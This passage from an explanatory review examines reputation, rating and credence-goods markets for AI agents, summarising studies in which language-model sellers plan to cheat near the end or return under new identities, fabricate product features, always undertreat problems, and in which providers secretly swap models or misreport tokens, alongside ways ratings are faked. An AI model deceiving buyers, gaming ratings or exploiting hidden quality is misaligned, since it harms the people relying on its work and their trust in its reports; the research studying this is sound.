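| Supplier that starts well, then commits fraud | 9.5% | 12.9% | 17.0% | 23.0% |
| Supplier that does cheap, poor work | 14.2% | 10.1% | 15.8% | 11.8% |
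| Supplier of random quality | 10.5% | 8.2% | 5.8% | 11.3% |

Ev-Trust was best at excluding dishonest raters and fraudulent suppliers. But suppliers of poor work got more business under it than under EigenTrust or ICFP. The drift measure may partly explain this, since a supplier whose work is always poor shows no sudden change.

### What the score can't see

A supplier that is wrong in a consistent way can score better than an honest one. With the same constants as before, an on-topic but wrong response might have a match of 0.6 and a drift of 0.1, which would raise trust from 0.5 to 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the honest supplier in the earlier example. Honest answers to varied questions also differ, so a supplier that handles many kinds of work could look less trustworthy than one that repeats a stock reply.

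The match measure doesn't solve this, because similarity in meaning shows only that a response addresses the request. A patch can address the right bug, follow the required format and still contain a fault. Someone has to test the patch to find the fault. The simulated cheats were also fairly simple: they followed set patterns, and none of them tailored its answers to the scoring formula.

Recommendations can also be manipulated, because the formula uses the same trust score for an agent's behaviour as a customer and its honesty about suppliers. An agent can be a good customer and still rate suppliers dishonestly. Suppose an agent has three neighbours that it trusts at 0.8, and each of them trusts a supplier at 0.2. The agent's indirect trust in the supplier is then 0.16. If three of the supplier's allies also earn a trust of 0.8 by behaving well as customers, and then report complete trust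 in the supplier, indirect trust triples to 0.48.

### How well language models use records

A good record helps only if agents respond to it sensibly. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared reputation with three other ways to support cooperation between language models:

- In *repetition*, the same players meet again and remember what happened.
- In *reputation*, players change partners each round but see the new partner's recent history.
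- In *mediation*, players can let a third party choose for them, under rules that everyone knows in advance.
- In *contracts*, players can agree on payments to each other that depend on what each one does.

The study used four games in which selfish choices lead to a poor result for everyone. They were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game, a three-player game about contributing to a shared fund, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players gain by undercutting each other's price. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without extended reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. Together, the models made more than 50,000 decisions.

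Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four methods can make cooperation an equilibrium if repeated games are likely enough to continue. In practice, the methods' results differed widely. Scores in the table range from 0 (nobody cooperates) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the result after simulated copying made the higher-earning models more common. The researchers couldn't calculate this for reputation.

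| Method | Average score | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with the histories of earlier partners too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Cooperation fell when the models had information about an agent's earlier partners, although in theory this extra history should have helped. If a record shows only that an agent defected, an observer can't tell whether it cheated a cooperative partner or punished a cheat. Information about the earlier partners resolves this. Showing fewer past rounds also tended to increase cooperation.

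The models defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they did little to reward good records. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediation are easier for models to use than reputation because they state how the incentives have changed. With reputation, a model has to predict behavior from a history, and the models had no agreed standard for interpreting one. Tewolde also cautions that the ranking applies to these particular versions of each method. A marketplace might get better results by showing a simple rating instead of a list of past moves. A supplier's record is also easier to interpret in a trust game with fixed roles, because an agent can refuse to deal with a cheat without cheating anyone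 itself.

Models respond to simple labels. de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, told models that their partner in a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma was cooperative, competitive or unknown. The partner followed a script that didn't depend on the label. Across Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperation averaged 58.5% with the cooperative label and 33.4% with the competitive one. The label affected GPT-4o almost as much as the partner's actual play did, but it had very little effect on people in an earlier version of the experiment. The newer reasoning models in the study also relied on reputation. A false label could therefore influence a model even after it has seen evidence to the contrary.

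### Sellers that plan around the ratings

Language models can also look for weaknesses in a rating system. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online marketplace with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. Sellers chose each product's real and advertised quality, and buyers rated their purchases with a thumbs up or down. An honest sale of a good product earned the seller $4, while passing off a poor product as good earned $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off. The researchers repeated the ten-round simulation five times.

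Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked about their plans and looked for five known ways to exploit ratings:

| Plan | How often it appeared |
|---|---|
| Cheat near the end, when ratings no longer matter | 100% |
| Return under a new identity to escape bad ratings | 63% |
| Cheat early, before any ratings appear | 43% |
| Build a good record on small sales, then cheat on larger ones | 23% |
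| Cheat during the delay before new ratings become visible | 16% |

These figures measure stated intentions, and actual cheating was less common. In about 46 of 357 sales per run (13%), the seller sold a poor product as a good one. When sellers could also back a claim with money they would lose if a buyer proved it false, this fell to 14 of 462 sales (3%).

The experiment is a weak test of whether ratings deter cheating. Buyers had so much money that they bought every product on offer, so bad ratings never reduced a seller's sales. A seller that cared only about profit would have cheated on every sale, with or without a reputation system. The sellers were more honest than their incentives required, but most of them still planned to escape bad ratings.

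### Newcomers and discarded identities

A new supplier has no record for a relying agent to check. If the agent refuses all newcomers, honest ones can never build a record, but if it treats them well, a cheat can return under a new identity after each bad rating. The models in CoopEval were more generous to partners without a history than to partners that had just cooperated, which would reward a cheat for starting again.

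In Ev-Trust, newcomers start with a trust of 0.5, so any supplier whose trust has fallen below that would gain by registering again. None of the malicious types in its simulations did this. New honest agents did last longer than new malicious ones. In one setting, the honest agents stayed in the market for an average of 45 rounds and the malicious ones for 10.

Suppose a cheat can complete *L* deals before its bad ratings become visible, and then starts again under a new identity. With the payoffs of $15, $25 and $5, it gains $10 more per deal than an honest supplier, so a new identity has to cost more than 10*L* dollars to deter it. Deposits and proofs of identity could impose such a cost.

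A trial period can have the same effect without a fee. Suppose newcomers earn only $5 per deal at first, because agents give them small jobs and check the results in full. Cheating and starting again then earns less than honest work if the trial lasts more than *L* deals. If bad ratings take three deals to appear, a trial of four deals is enough. An honest newcomer loses $40 in earnings only once, while a cheat loses it each time it returns. Faster ratings also help honest newcomers, because the trial can be shorter.

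### False ratings in a working registry

Cheats can also invent good ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a system that records agents' identities and ratings on public blockchains so that strangers can assess each other. From its launch in early 2026 to 13 May, the system attracted 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 ratings on the three networks studied. Most registrations were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and listed a service.

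The system stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do it from another account. Xiong and colleagues looked for groups of reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. These groups included 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Shared funding doesn't prove collusion, because one company can fund accounts for many genuine users. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, leaving the same scores and labels each time. Without the suspect ratings, 78% of rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would have no ratings.

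On each network, at least 98.7% of ratings included no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. Submitting a typical rating cost $0.003 to $0.055, and one perfect rating was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90 out of 100. Because the system accepts almost any number as a score, one extreme rating can also cancel out many earlier ones. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

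The system's designers warn against using the raw average and expect other services to filter the ratings. Xiong and colleagues found that adequate filters did not yet exist. They recommend fixed scales, limits on each reviewer's influence, proof of a real transaction, and a median instead of an average. They also suggest treating accounts funded from the same source as one reviewer.

Each of these measures makes manipulation harder, but a determined supplier can get around some of them. To control a median, an attacker needs about as many false ratings as there are honest ones, which isn't many when rated agents have an average of only two to seven ratings. A supplier can also create proof of payment by hiring itself through another account, and it loses only the transaction fees. Rules against collusion can't correct a rating from an honest customer who didn't notice that the work was bad.

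## Suppliers whose quality cannot be judged even afterwards

Ratings help only if customers can eventually tell good work from bad. A coding agent that merges a bad patch usually finds out when something breaks, and it can then warn others. But even if buyers find out later, a market can fail because they can't judge quality when they pay.

### How hidden quality drives out good suppliers

Suppose that three equally common kinds of supplier summarise contracts for other agents.

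| Supplier | Value of a summary to the buyer | Cost of producing it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 12 | 9 |
| Average | 8 | 7 |
| Careless | 4 | 2 |

A buyer who can't tell careful, average-quality and careless suppliers apart will pay at most 8, the average value across all three. Careful suppliers would lose money at that price, so they leave. The average value then falls to 6, which is less than average-quality suppliers need, so they leave too. Only careless suppliers remain, although all three kinds could trade profitably if buyers could see quality.

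*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates this process with used cars. In its model, car quality ranges from 0 to 2, with every level equally common. A car of quality *q* is worth *q* to its owner and 1.5*q* to a buyer. At any price *p* up to 2, owners offer only cars worth less than *p* to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2 and the average car is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer. Nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Dishonesty therefore does harm by driving out honest trade as well as by cheating buyers.

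*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies the argument to public registries of AI agents. A listing describes what an agent can do and how to call it, but not how often its results are correct. An agent that summarizes contracts reliably and one that produces fluent but wrong summaries can publish the same listing, so the reliable agent earns nothing extra for its greater effort. The argument is theoretical and uses no data from a working registry.

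Akerlof's remedies include guarantees and brand names. Both work for cars because an owner eventually learns whether the car is bad, and can then claim on the guarantee or avoid the brand. Mittal adds test tasks whose answers the buyer already knows. These can reveal poor quality that ordinary use would not, as long as the supplier can't tell them from real tasks.

### Work that the buyer can never judge

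A *credence good* is a good or service whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. Suppose an agent orders a literature search and receives twenty relevant papers. It can confirm that each one exists and is on topic, but it can't tell that the supplier missed ten important ones. Similarly, when a security review finds nothing, the code may be safe, or the reviewer may barely have looked at it. A year without a breach doesn't show which is true, because perhaps nobody tried to attack the code.

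In other cases, the buyer can see that a problem has gone but not whether solving it required so much work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways in which a seller can exploit a buyer's ignorance:

- *Undertreatment* means doing too little to solve the problem.
- *Overtreatment* means doing more than the problem requires, such as rewriting a whole module when changing one setting would be enough.
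- *Overcharging* means billing for work that the seller didn't do, such as tests that it never ran.

AI companies already have similar opportunities to cheat customers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a company could sell access to one language model and secretly run a smaller one. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), no single response reveals the switch if the company makes it for only some requests. Honest companies also run the same model with different settings, so an unusual response proves little. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) describes how a company that charges by the token, a short piece of text that a model processes, can overcharge by misreporting how many tokens a response contained. Charging by the character removes the incentive to do this.

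Two rules can limit such fraud. *Liability* requires the seller to solve the buyer's problem, so it prevents undertreatment. *Verifiability* means the buyer can see which treatment the seller performed, so it prevents overcharging. But a liable mechanic can still do a small repair that is sufficient and charge for a large one, and a mechanic who has to show the customer the old part can still replace one that worked.

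### How people behaved in an experimental market

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested both rules with 936 students, in groups of four sellers and four buyers who played for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer had either a major or a minor problem, with equal probability, and didn't know which. A full treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either problem, while a quick treatment cost 2 and solved only a minor one. Sellers set a price for each treatment, and buyers decided whether to trade. The seller then learned the problem and chose a treatment and which of the two prices to charge. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and anyone who didn't trade got 1.6.

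Buyers in the experiment learned only their earnings afterwards, but from these they could tell whether the problem had been solved. A client of a security reviewer may never find that out, so buyers of some agent services have less information than the buyers in the experiment did.

Without rules, a selfish seller always gives the quick treatment and charges the higher price. The quick treatment solves the problem half of the time, so the buyer earns 5 minus the price on average. Prices were whole numbers, so a buyer does better than the 1.6 from staying out only if the price is 3 or less. But a seller who charges 3 earns only 1, so in theory nobody trades.

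Under liability, a buyer can pay up to 8 and still gain, which leaves the seller a profit. Under verifiability, a selfish seller chooses whichever treatment earns it more. It can remove its reason to cheat by setting prices that earn it the same on both, for example 6 for the quick treatment and 10 for the full one. In theory, either rule should be enough to make the market efficient.

The table shows the results when each buyer faced one seller at a time and couldn't recognise sellers from earlier rounds. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved.

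| Rule | Buyers who traded | Major problems undertreated | Overcharging | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | – | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | – | 75% | 84% |
| Both | 82% | – | – | 81% |

Liability worked about as well as predicted, but verifiability made almost no difference. Only about 4% of sellers' price pairs under verifiability gave them the same profit on both treatments. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which would have split the gains equally if the seller was honest. But sellers earned 4 on the quick treatment and only 2 on the full one at those prices, so they profited more by undertreating. Even without rules, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

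When buyers could choose between four sellers, prices fell by about 2 and more buyers traded, but cheating did not fall overall. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before also did little to reduce undertreatment. Dulleck and colleagues point out that reputation had much larger effects in similar experiments where buyers always discovered cheating. A buyer with a minor problem who gets a quick treatment learns nothing about whether the seller would have treated a major problem properly.

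Liability succeeded, but it may be hard to impose in a marketplace for agents. Dulleck and colleagues note that someone has to be able to prove the outcome, and that the outcome may also depend on what the buyer did. An agent seeking compensation for a poor security review would have to find the flaw and show that it was in the code during the review. Verifiability would be easier to provide, for example through records of which model ran and which files it read.

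### GPT-5.1 as both buyer and seller

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran this market with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, playing four sellers and four buyers. The sellers always competed for the buyers. The prompts either gave sellers no particular goal or told them to maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness, or maximise the combined payoff of seller and buyer. Sellers without customers got nothing instead of 1.6, so in theory buyers would trade at a price of 3 even without rules.

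In one-round markets with no rules, buyers stayed out unless the sellers aimed to maximise the combined payoff, when prices were very low. Sellers with a selfish goal or no goal always planned to give the quick treatment and charge the higher price. Sellers with a fairness goal were mostly honest, but buyers avoided them too, even though honest treatment at their average prices of 4 and 8 would have earned a buyer about 4. Buyers saw only the prices, so they missed good deals, much as in Akerlof's market.

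Every buyer traded under liability, and every buyer also traded under verifiability when the sellers had no goal. Those sellers charged on average 4 for the quick treatment and 7 for the full one. At those prices, a seller earns more from the quick treatment, and a buyer who always receives the quick treatment earns 1 on average, less than by staying out. Erlei and Meub conclude that the buyers responded to how low the prices were and did not work out what the prices implied about a seller's incentives.

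In markets that lasted 16 rounds, sellers lowered their prices and most buyers learned to trade, but the cheating continued. The table compares the human players with GPT-5.1 when its sellers had no particular goal. All of these markets had competition and no liability.

| Market | Players | Buyers who traded | Average price paid | Major problems undertreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | People | 73% | 5.35 | 73% |
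| No rules | GPT-5.1 | 77% | 4.66 | 100% |
| Recognisable sellers | People | 85% | 5.80 | 64% |
| Recognisable sellers | GPT-5.1 | 88% | 4.63 | 87% |
| Verifiability | People | 88% | 5.19 | 53% |
| Verifiability | GPT-5.1 | 99% | 2.70 | 100% |
| Verifiability and recognisable sellers | People | 93% | 5.58 | 36% |
| Verifiability and recognisable sellers | GPT-5.1 | Over 99% | 2.89 | 99% |

In the market without rules, GPT-5.1 buyers paid 4.66 for a treatment that almost never solved major problems. If half of problems are major, buyers earn about 0.34 per round this way, much less than the 1.6 they would get by staying out. Trade was also more concentrated than among people, with about three buyers per active seller compared with one and a half.

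Efficiency is harder to compare. In the market without rules, Erlei and Meub score GPT-5.1 at 47% and people at 13%, but human sellers got 1.6 when they didn't trade, which changes the baseline. Total income per round was nearly the same, at 14.6 for GPT-5.1 and 14.3 for people. Even this comparison probably overstates GPT-5.1's performance, because its buyers' reported profits imply that only about 37% of those treated had major problems, although the design called for half. With half, the same behaviour would have produced a total of about 11.

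By the same calculation, the share of major problems ranges from 27% to 60% in other GPT-5.1 markets. This variation casts doubt on some of the paper's conclusions about income. For example, when sellers had no goal, total income was 14.6 without verifiability and 8.0 with it, but the difference probably reflects the mix of problems more than the rule. The figures for fraud and prices don't have this weakness.

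The sellers' goals made the largest difference. Without rules, sellers with a fairness goal undertreated 2% of major problems, and those maximising the combined payoff undertreated 6%. Total income was about 22 out of a possible 24. But sellers with a fairness goal just broke even and those maximising the combined payoff lost 0.8 per round, while sellers with no goal earned 2.0. Operators that copy whichever configuration earns the most would soon replace both of these types.

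Verifiability helped with this. With it, sellers whose goal was fairness earned 0.85 per round, compared with 0.69 for sellers with no goal and 0.54 for selfish ones. However, all four sellers in a market had the same goal, so the experiment can't show whether honest sellers would survive competition with selfish ones.

It also can't show how other models would behave. All eight players were copies of GPT-5.1, so any quirk of that model affected both buyers and sellers. A buyer running on another model might reason better about prices, or remember which sellers cheated and avoid them. But GPT-5.1 answered every comprehension question correctly and still bought on bad terms, which is enough to show that understanding a market's rules doesn't guarantee sensible buying.

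### Penalties based on complaints

A marketplace that can't judge quality may still receive complaints. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a marketplace, with language models writing the product listings. The simulation used real product catalogues, so the researchers knew which claims were false, but the platform didn't have this information.

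The models often invented product features when they had to compete. Even when they were told to list only real features, 63–80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false. Language models acting as buyers strongly preferred listings with invented features to listings without them.

The platform observes only a complaint rate, *D*:

*D* = *p*₁*H* + *p*₂(1 − *H*) + random noise

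Here *H* is the harm from false claims, *p*₁ is the probability that a misled buyer complains, and *p*₂ is the probability that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake. Honest sellers therefore still get complaints, and a platform that reduced reputation in proportion to all complaints would punish them too.

Yang and colleagues' rule instead ignores complaints up to a threshold, τ. The loss of reputation in each round is

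*s*(1 + λ*R*) × max(0, *D* − τ),

where *R* is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1, and *s* sets the overall strength. Reputation recovers gradually, and sellers with a low reputation make fewer sales.

To set τ, the platform treats the complaint rate of the sellers with the fewest complaints as the normal level of mistaken complaints, then adds a margin. In the main simulation, the normal level was 5% and τ was 7.5%. This works only if enough sellers are nearly honest for the platform to estimate the normal level.

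The factor λ makes penalties harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers examine their claims less closely and so complain less often about false ones. With λ at 3.6, a complaint rate of 10% reduces a top-rated seller's reputation by 0.115*s*, compared with 0.025*s* for a seller with a reputation near zero. The platform can't work out λ from complaints, because it never learns which buyers were misled, so Yang and colleagues had to assume how quickly scrutiny falls as reputation rises.

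Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty that counted every complaint. The rule also protected buyers by reducing the sales of sellers that lied, whether or not they changed their behaviour.

The penalty alone barely changed what the sellers wrote. Yang and colleagues tested Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash as sellers. Each seller could see its rating and sales in every round, but most kept inventing features as both fell. Fabrication dropped only when a program responded to a fall in reputation by adding a note about the loss, with an instruction to reverse the latest change. When the note stayed in place for later rounds, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two models. A note of similar length about the listing's organisation and wording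 had almost no effect.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because the sellers became more honest only after lying had reduced their sales. But the note also told the sellers what to do, and no group received the same note without a penalty, so some of the improvement may have come from following instructions. Telling the sellers in every round that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales worked less well, and fabrication stayed near 50%.

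A fully rational cheat would work out without a note how complaints affect future sales, then lie just enough to stay at the threshold. If misled buyers complain 30% of the time, it could invent 10% of its added features and keep its complaint rate at 7.5%, with no penalty. But when the models were told to stay just below the threshold, they invented 47–77% of the features they added and lost their reputations. A penalty large enough to deter a rational cheat may therefore have little effect on a language model that doesn't connect its falling sales with its own false claims.

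The rule also depends on misled buyers complaining noticeably more often than satisfied ones. In the simulation, it failed when the two rates were too close. If a security reviewer misses a flaw and nobody has exploited it, the client has no more reason to complain than a client whose code is safe, so complaints can't distinguish careless reviewers from careful ones.

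## How language-model agents check their partners in experiments

The students in Goeschl and Jarke's experiment checked their partners less once those partners had behaved well for a few rounds. Chen tested whether language models do the same when a wrong decision can end the game for them.

### An escape room with a scripted teammate

In Chen's escape-room game, four agents, A to D, need a four-part password to get out. Each agent has an arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part of the password. For the other three puzzles, it sees only which agents have endorsed an answer, not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pay a coin to see and solve another puzzle, volunteer a password that uses answers other agents have endorsed, or pass.

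A correct password lets every surviving agent escape, a wrong one kills the volunteer, and one agent dies at random if nobody volunteers. Each agent starts with four coins and scores the number it has left if it escapes, or zero if it doesn't.

Copies of one language model play A, B and C, while D follows a script that determines which games it answers wrongly. Nobody tells the others about D's mistakes. They can infer a mistake only when an agent solves D's puzzle and gets a different answer, or when a volunteer dies.

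The agents play a series of games and carry a running summary from one game to the next. Chen compares them with a memoryless version of each model. The experiment included at least 50 games for each memoryless model, five runs in which D was always right, and ten runs of 11 games for each of five schedules of mistakes.

### Checking a reliable team less

The table gives the number of checks per game by the three agents together, counting only games in which D's answer was right.

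| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong in first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

When D was reliable, the four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60–85%, much as trusters do in the evolutionary model. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how much it checked. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is unclear, because Chen marks its drop as statistically significant in the results table but says in the appendix it could be due to chance.

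Most of the reduction was in checks of puzzles other than D's. Opus agents without memory checked D's puzzle about 1.2 times per game, roughly a quarter of all their checks, while those with memory checked it about 0.2 times. Checks of the other three puzzles fell by about 2.5 per game in total. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agents rarely checked D even without memory. The models therefore seem to have learned to trust a team that kept escaping, not just the one teammate whose record Chen controlled.

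### After a mistake

When D was right for three games and then wrong in the next two, checking rose again. Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game over the run instead of 1.3, and Sonnet averaged 2.9 instead of 2.2.

When D made a mistake in the first game, before any trust had formed, Opus and GPT-5.1 afterwards checked more than they did when D was always right, but less than their memoryless versions did. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as its memoryless version. On average, Sonnet checked as much as it did when D was always right.

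The models also differed in whom they checked. An even spread would put 25% of checks on D. After D's mistake in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, compared with 3%. Opus and Sonnet kept spreading their checks evenly across the team, so they checked teammates who had made no mistakes as often as D. They did single D out after two mistakes in a row, as the next table shows.

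| Games in which D was wrong | Opus checks aimed at D | Sonnet checks aimed at D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 24% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 and 5 | 37% | 24% |
| 1 and 2 | 53% | 57% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 59% | 45% |

The agents became much more suspicious of D when it made two mistakes in a row than when its two mistakes were four games apart, even though the second of the separated mistakes was more recent. Chen suggests that the agents' summaries turn adjacent mistakes into a simple story that D is unreliable.

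Part of the difference comes from how Chen averaged the games. When D was wrong in games 1 and 5, the average includes games 2 to 4, when D had made only one mistake. A rough correction would lower the figures for two adjacent mistakes to about 43% for Opus and 46% for Sonnet. The spacing of the mistakes therefore clearly mattered for Sonnet, but the evidence for Opus is weaker than it looks.

Trust generally took longer to recover than to form. Models checked a reliable partner, D, less within a few games, but after D made a mistake, most were still checking it more than that when the run ended. The effect of the mistakes' timing varied by model. In the last three games, Opus directed 39% of its checks at D if D had failed in games 4 and 5, compared with 55% if it had failed in games 1 and 2. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead directed a larger share of their checks at D after the later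 failures, so a good early record seems to have helped D with Opus but hurt it with the other two.

### Why the constant checker scored worst

GPT-5.1 had the highest average score under every schedule, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had by far the lowest. When D made mistakes, the Flash agents made 5.6 checks per game and 44% of the agents survived, while the GPT-5.1 agents made 1.9 checks per game and 84% survived. Of the Flash agents' deaths, 99% happened because nobody had volunteered.

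The rules of the game explain much of this. An agent can't check and volunteer in the same round, so if every agent checks, one of them dies. Even for GPT-5.1, 68% of deaths happened this way. Checks also lower the score directly, because they use coins and the score is the number of coins left unspent. The Flash agents scored about 0.9 coins, and GPT-5.1's scored 2.9. If the Flash agents had survived as often as GPT-5.1's, they would have scored about 1.8, so roughly half of the gap came from deaths and half from the coins spent on checks.

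Flash's caution did protect its agents from wrong passwords, which killed about 0.6% of them per game, compared with about 5% of GPT-5.1's. Flash might have come first if waiting had been harmless and a wrong password had killed the whole team.

Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy. That is right where delay does serious harm, such as during an outage. But a coding agent can usually leave a bug unfixed for another hour while it tests a patch, so the result is little help in deciding how much a coding agent should check.

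The ranking of the other models depended on D's reliability. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 coins when D was always right, almost matching GPT-5.1, but only 1.92 when D failed in the first two games. Sonnet dropped from 3.08 to 2.71.

D's mistakes followed a fixed schedule, so the experiment did not include a supplier that earns trust and then exploits it. Such a supplier would have had plenty of opportunity, since the GPT-5.1 agents together checked a reliable D only about once in 17 games. Chen also did not test any newer models.

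### Newer models and the right amount of checking

The escape-room experiment measures whether a model checks less, but not whether it checks the right amount. To measure that, Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios in which they could calculate the best choice exactly. In each, a model makes three consecutive decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a task, test the partner's work, help or take over. The instructions state the costs and how the partner's performance can change.

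GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 57–82%, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 62%.

The models often checked their partners needlessly. In 74 scenarios, a model could pay to test a partner before deciding how to proceed, and the test was worth its price in 42 of them. In the other 32, Sonnet 5 bought a test 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 needless tests would have been useless even if they were free, because no result could have improved a later decision. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying.

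Models could respond to evidence in the right direction and still choose badly. Chu and Huang gave them 36 pairs of histories in which the evidence about the partner differed. Sonnet 5 always changed or kept its choice when it should have, but it made the best choice for both histories in only 86% of pairs. In one example, the best choice was to keep the ordinary contract after a partner's success and tie pay to performance after a failure. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash instead tied pay to performance after a success and paid for a full guarantee after a failure. Giving models the exact probabilities corrected some errors but introduced others.

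### Identifying a saboteur without acting on it

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between judgement and action in negotiations. Five agents negotiate a project with five open issues, such as budget and location, and a deal passes if four of the agents accept it. Each agent has private values for the options and a minimum it should accept. One agent secretly tries to prevent any deal and disguises this as ordinary bargaining. Every game contains deals that meet the minimums of all four honest agents, so they can always succeed without the saboteur.

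The same agents played 20 games, and the researchers ran each version ten times. Agents did not retain earlier conversations but kept a score from 0 to 1 for each of the others. Sarker and colleagues call this score trust, but it estimates reliability, as in Ev-Trust. The agents could not buy checks. They produced the scores by entering reports of good and bad behaviour into the BRS formula, by following a fixed rubric, or by using their own criteria, depending on the version.

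The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning. The researchers set aside the other models because those models either agreed almost every time anyway or often accepted deals below their own minimum. In groups with two agents told to bargain hard, the saboteur received the lowest score in 82.5–100% of assessments by the fifth game.

These scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals for either model. Grok did much better when it also received instructions on how to use the scores in its proposals and votes. The table shows how often it reached a deal in groups with one hard bargainer. Without scores, it reached one in 45.5% of games.

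| How agents produced the scores | Scores only | Scores and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| BRS formula | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| Fixed rubric | 37.0% | 58.0% |
| Own criteria | 45.0% | 68.5% |

Without useful scores, the instructions did not significantly increase how often Grok reached a deal. It did so in 49% of games when every score stayed at 0.5 and in 55.5% when the scores were random. When the researchers gave agents the instructions along with scores that other agents had formed without the instructions, the deal rate rose to 61.5–66%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the scores better, not from more accurate scores.

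Gemini formed the most accurate scores but benefited less. Its largest gain was 16 points, and it had no significant gain in groups with two hard bargainers. In about 90% of its failed games in those groups, an honest agent had proposed a deal that met every honest agent's minimum, but one hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. That bargainer had usually identified the saboteur but almost never recognised that the saboteur's vote against the deal made its own vote decisive.

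### What models expect of a stranger

An agent with no record of a supplier needs a starting estimate of its reliability. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) measured a version of this estimate using the trust game, in which the money sent triples.

Researchers showed a model the results of five past games and asked what fraction the next recipient would return. They then generated five new results from its answer, showed it those, and asked again. After about 20 repetitions, the starting data no longer mattered and the answers reflected the model's own expectations. They did this for 20 models, with 270 series of 30 repetitions each.

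In Johnson and Mislin's collection of experiments, people returned an average of 37% of the money they received. GPT-4.1's predictions were the closest to the human results, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns. The answers from some models, such as Qwen2.5-72B, formed two separate clusters. A sender whose money is tripled gains only if the recipient returns more than a third of it, so two models with slightly different predictions could make opposite decisions about the same stranger.

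GPT-4.1's expectations also depended on how the sender was described. It expected recipients to return about 18% to a sender who was neither warm nor competent, 20% to one who was only competent, 35% to one who was only warm, and 45% to one who was both. If models treat customers the way they expect others to, a supplier running on GPT-4.1 might do better work for a friendly customer than for a skilled one. However, GPT-4.1's expectations predicted its own returns only slightly better than the human results did.

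### Promises that agents plan to break

Agents sometimes announce what they are about to do, and their partners may act on the announcement. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*When Agents Lie*, 2026) tested whether models do what they announce. In each round, five agents each wrote a private plan, took turns announcing an action, and then chose what to do. Afterwards they saw everyone's choices and rated each other. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games, with 20 series of ten rounds for each group.

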